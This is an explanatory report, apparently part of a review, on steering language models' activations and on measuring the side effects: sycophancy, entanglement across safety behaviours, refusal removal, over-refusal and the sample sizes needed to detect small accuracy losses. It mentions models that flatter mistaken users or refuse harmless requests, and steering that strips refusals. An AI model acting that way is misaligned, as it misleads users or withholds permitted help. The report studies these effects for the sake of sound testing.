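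The audit also found a side effect that would look like success on a sycophancy score. Luo and colleagues tested Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 64 facts, using one prompt per fact in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They scored each model's answers in two ways, which gave four sets of scores. Steering improved all four when the user was wrong, but lowered three of them when the user was right. In those three cases, the vector seems to have made the model more likely to contradict users.

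In the multiple-choice test, the only set of scores that held up both for mistaken users and for users who were right came from Qwen. But in free-form answers read by human raters, steering helped DeepSeek more. It corrected mistaken users 17 percentage points more often, without clear harm when the user was right, while Qwen improved by only 2 points. These comparisons are noisy because they cover only 64 facts, but they show why multiple-choice results need to be checked in free-form text. The automatic judge also needed checking, because its agreement with the human raters fell well below the level the researchers had set in advance.

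### Safety side effects and fixed settings

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured how steering one safety behaviour changes others. They applied five methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and tested them on 18 datasets that cover nine areas, including refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour and reasoning. Their measure of side effects is

entanglement = √( average of (score after − score before)² )

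over all datasets outside the steered area. If one of 16 datasets falls by 20 points and the others don't change, entanglement is 5 points, the same as if all 16 changed by 5. Gains count as much as losses, so developers also need the separate results.

Average entanglement on reasoning stayed below 2 percent, but social behaviour changed much more, so a developer who tested only reasoning would have missed most of the side effects. The side effects found in one model family are also a poor guide to those in another. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Removing refusals made Llama much worse on bias and moral judgement but hardly affected Qwen.

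Siu and colleagues searched for the steering layer and strength in each model and rejected any setting with a KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions. Without this limit, entanglement often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination. The datasets contain no mathematics problems and no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so tests on them would miss two of the most common kinds of damage.

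*FaithSteer-BENCH*, by Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), tests whether a setting works without further tuning. The researchers use held-out questions to choose one strength for each method, then apply three pass-or-fail checks at that strength: whether steering works, whether general abilities survive, and whether the effect persists when the prompt changes. They report full results for two methods of steering refusal, contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention, in four models (two Llama 2 models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 7B). None of the eight combinations of method and model passed all three checks. General abilities survived in all four models with contrastive activation addition but in none with inference-time intervention.

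These verdicts depend on strict thresholds. Contrastive activation addition raised the average probability of the intended answer in Llama 2 7B from 0.65 to 0.77, but still failed the check for whether steering works. The hardest prompt change was encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. The probability then fell to about 0.5 in nearly every case, the same as guessing between two options. A model that can't decode the question would guess with or without steering, so this result is little evidence about the steering. All the tests are multiple choice, so they would also miss the loss of coherence that Izawa and colleagues found.

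### How many questions does a one-point loss require?

Suppose a model answers the same questions before and after an intervention. Only the questions it gets right one time and wrong the other help to tell the two versions apart. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) call these flips in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. If 55 out of every 1,000 questions flip from right to wrong and 45 flip from wrong to right, the flip rate is 10 percent and the intervention lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point.

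The number of questions needed, in the form given by Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, is

N = ( (1.96 + 0.84) · σ / δ )²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real loss at 80 percent. The loss δ is 0.01, and the variance σ² is the flip rate minus δ², or 0.0999. So N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0999 ÷ 0.01², or about 7,800 questions.

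| Questions | Chance of detecting a 1-point loss | Loss detected 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7% | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 17% | 2.8 points |
| 7,800 | 80% | 1 point |
| 14,000 (about all of MMLU) | 96% | 0.7 points |

*Assuming a flip rate of 10 percent.*

On a test of 200 questions, the developer can expect 11 new errors and 9 new correct answers. The difference of 2 is smaller than its random variation of about 4.5, so the damaged model will match or beat the original more than a third of the time. Many of the studies of collateral damage used tests of about this size.

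The number of questions needed is proportional to the flip rate, from about 3,900 at 5 percent to 15,700 at 20 percent. A pilot run can measure the rate. Kübler and colleagues found that 1.3 percent of answers flipped when they ran the same Llama model again, and up to 2.8 percent when they changed the hardware or software. Compressing the model raised the rate to between 4 and 13 percent. With about 20,000 questions, they detected a 0.3-point loss in a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama, which a rule that ignores losses below 2 points would have missed.

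Testing the two versions on different questions would take far more questions, about 37,000 for each version at an accuracy of about 62 percent. Kotawala also warns that a common shortcut, adjusting the output of a standard calculator for shared questions, can give half the number needed.

Comparing families takes even more data. To show that an intervention lowers one family's accuracy by a point more than another's, a developer must subtract one uncertain loss from another. If flips in the two models are independent, this doubles the number of questions needed to about 15,700, more than MMLU contains.

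Raj's rule accepts a setting only if the worse end of the confidence interval is within the limit. This is better for safety testing because a small test tends to reject undamaged models rather than pass damaged ones. With a flip rate of 10 percent and a 1-point limit, the test would need about 7,800 questions to give a model with no loss an 80 percent chance of passing.

### A test procedure for a new family

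Each step below addresses a documented failure. The order and combination of steps are judgement calls, because nobody has tested the whole procedure against a shorter one. The procedure is written for steering. For rerouting, unlearning and editing, the developer would tune loss weights or edit settings instead of α, and would measure the relative dose by comparing activations before and after the intervention.

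1. Measure the usual activation length at every candidate layer, at the numerical precision that the finished system will use. A strength that steered Qwen3 had no effect in Gemma 3 until researchers adjusted it for scale, so experiments support this step. Measuring with and without the first token is a judgement, based on how far one massive activation can distort an average.

2. Search the layers again. In the experiments of Izawa and colleagues, persona directions settled after layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B but layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, or about 71 and 44 percent of the depth. Raj found a similar gap, and the damage from adaptive RMU varied sharply between layers. The evidence for a fresh search is strong, although it doesn't show which layer a given family will need.

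3. Set the strength as a relative dose, starting low, and stop when the KL divergence on ordinary prompts passes a fixed limit. Experiments support both the common scale and the use of a limit. The usual value of 0.1 is a convention, and a developer may need a stricter one.

4. If the method acts only under certain conditions, count how often it acts on ordinary text. One of the boundary methods of Herbster and colleagues lowered Llama's general abilities when they steered toward honesty, but not Qwen's. In Llama, the activations of neutral text lay near the boundary or on the dishonest side of it, so the method altered text that needed no correction. The count should cover every language that the system will serve, since a cap set on English text would alter typical answers in 30 other languages.

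5. Compare the intervention with a good prompt, and with random vectors that cause the same KL divergence on unrelated text. The case for the random vectors rests on experiments in several families. Yang and colleagues tested the prompting baseline only on Gemma 2, so requiring it elsewhere is a judgement, but it costs little and might make the intervention unnecessary.

6. Have the model write long answers and hold conversations of several turns. Grade coherence, count repetition, and report answers that never end instead of dropping them. People should check a sample of the automatic grades. Experiments in Llama and Qwen support the writing tests, but how many turns and samples are enough is a judgement.

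7. Test mathematics and over-refusal separately from knowledge. Raj's steered models lost mathematics, and rerouted models refused more harmless requests, while their knowledge scores held up. In SteerScope, the ranking of methods by false refusals had little or even negative correlation with their ranking on most other measures, so no other score can stand in for it. The harmless prompts must sound dangerous and must not come from the retain set.

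8. Fix all the settings, then run the final tests once on new questions, with sample sizes based on the pilot's flip rate. Most of the settings that Raj chose under the strictest limit failed such a test. If a setting fails, the developer should collect new questions before trying another. Experiments and standard statistics support this step. How large a loss to accept is a judgement that depends on the use: a point of trivia may matter little to a bank's assistant, while a point of arithmetic could mean thousands of wrong loan payments.
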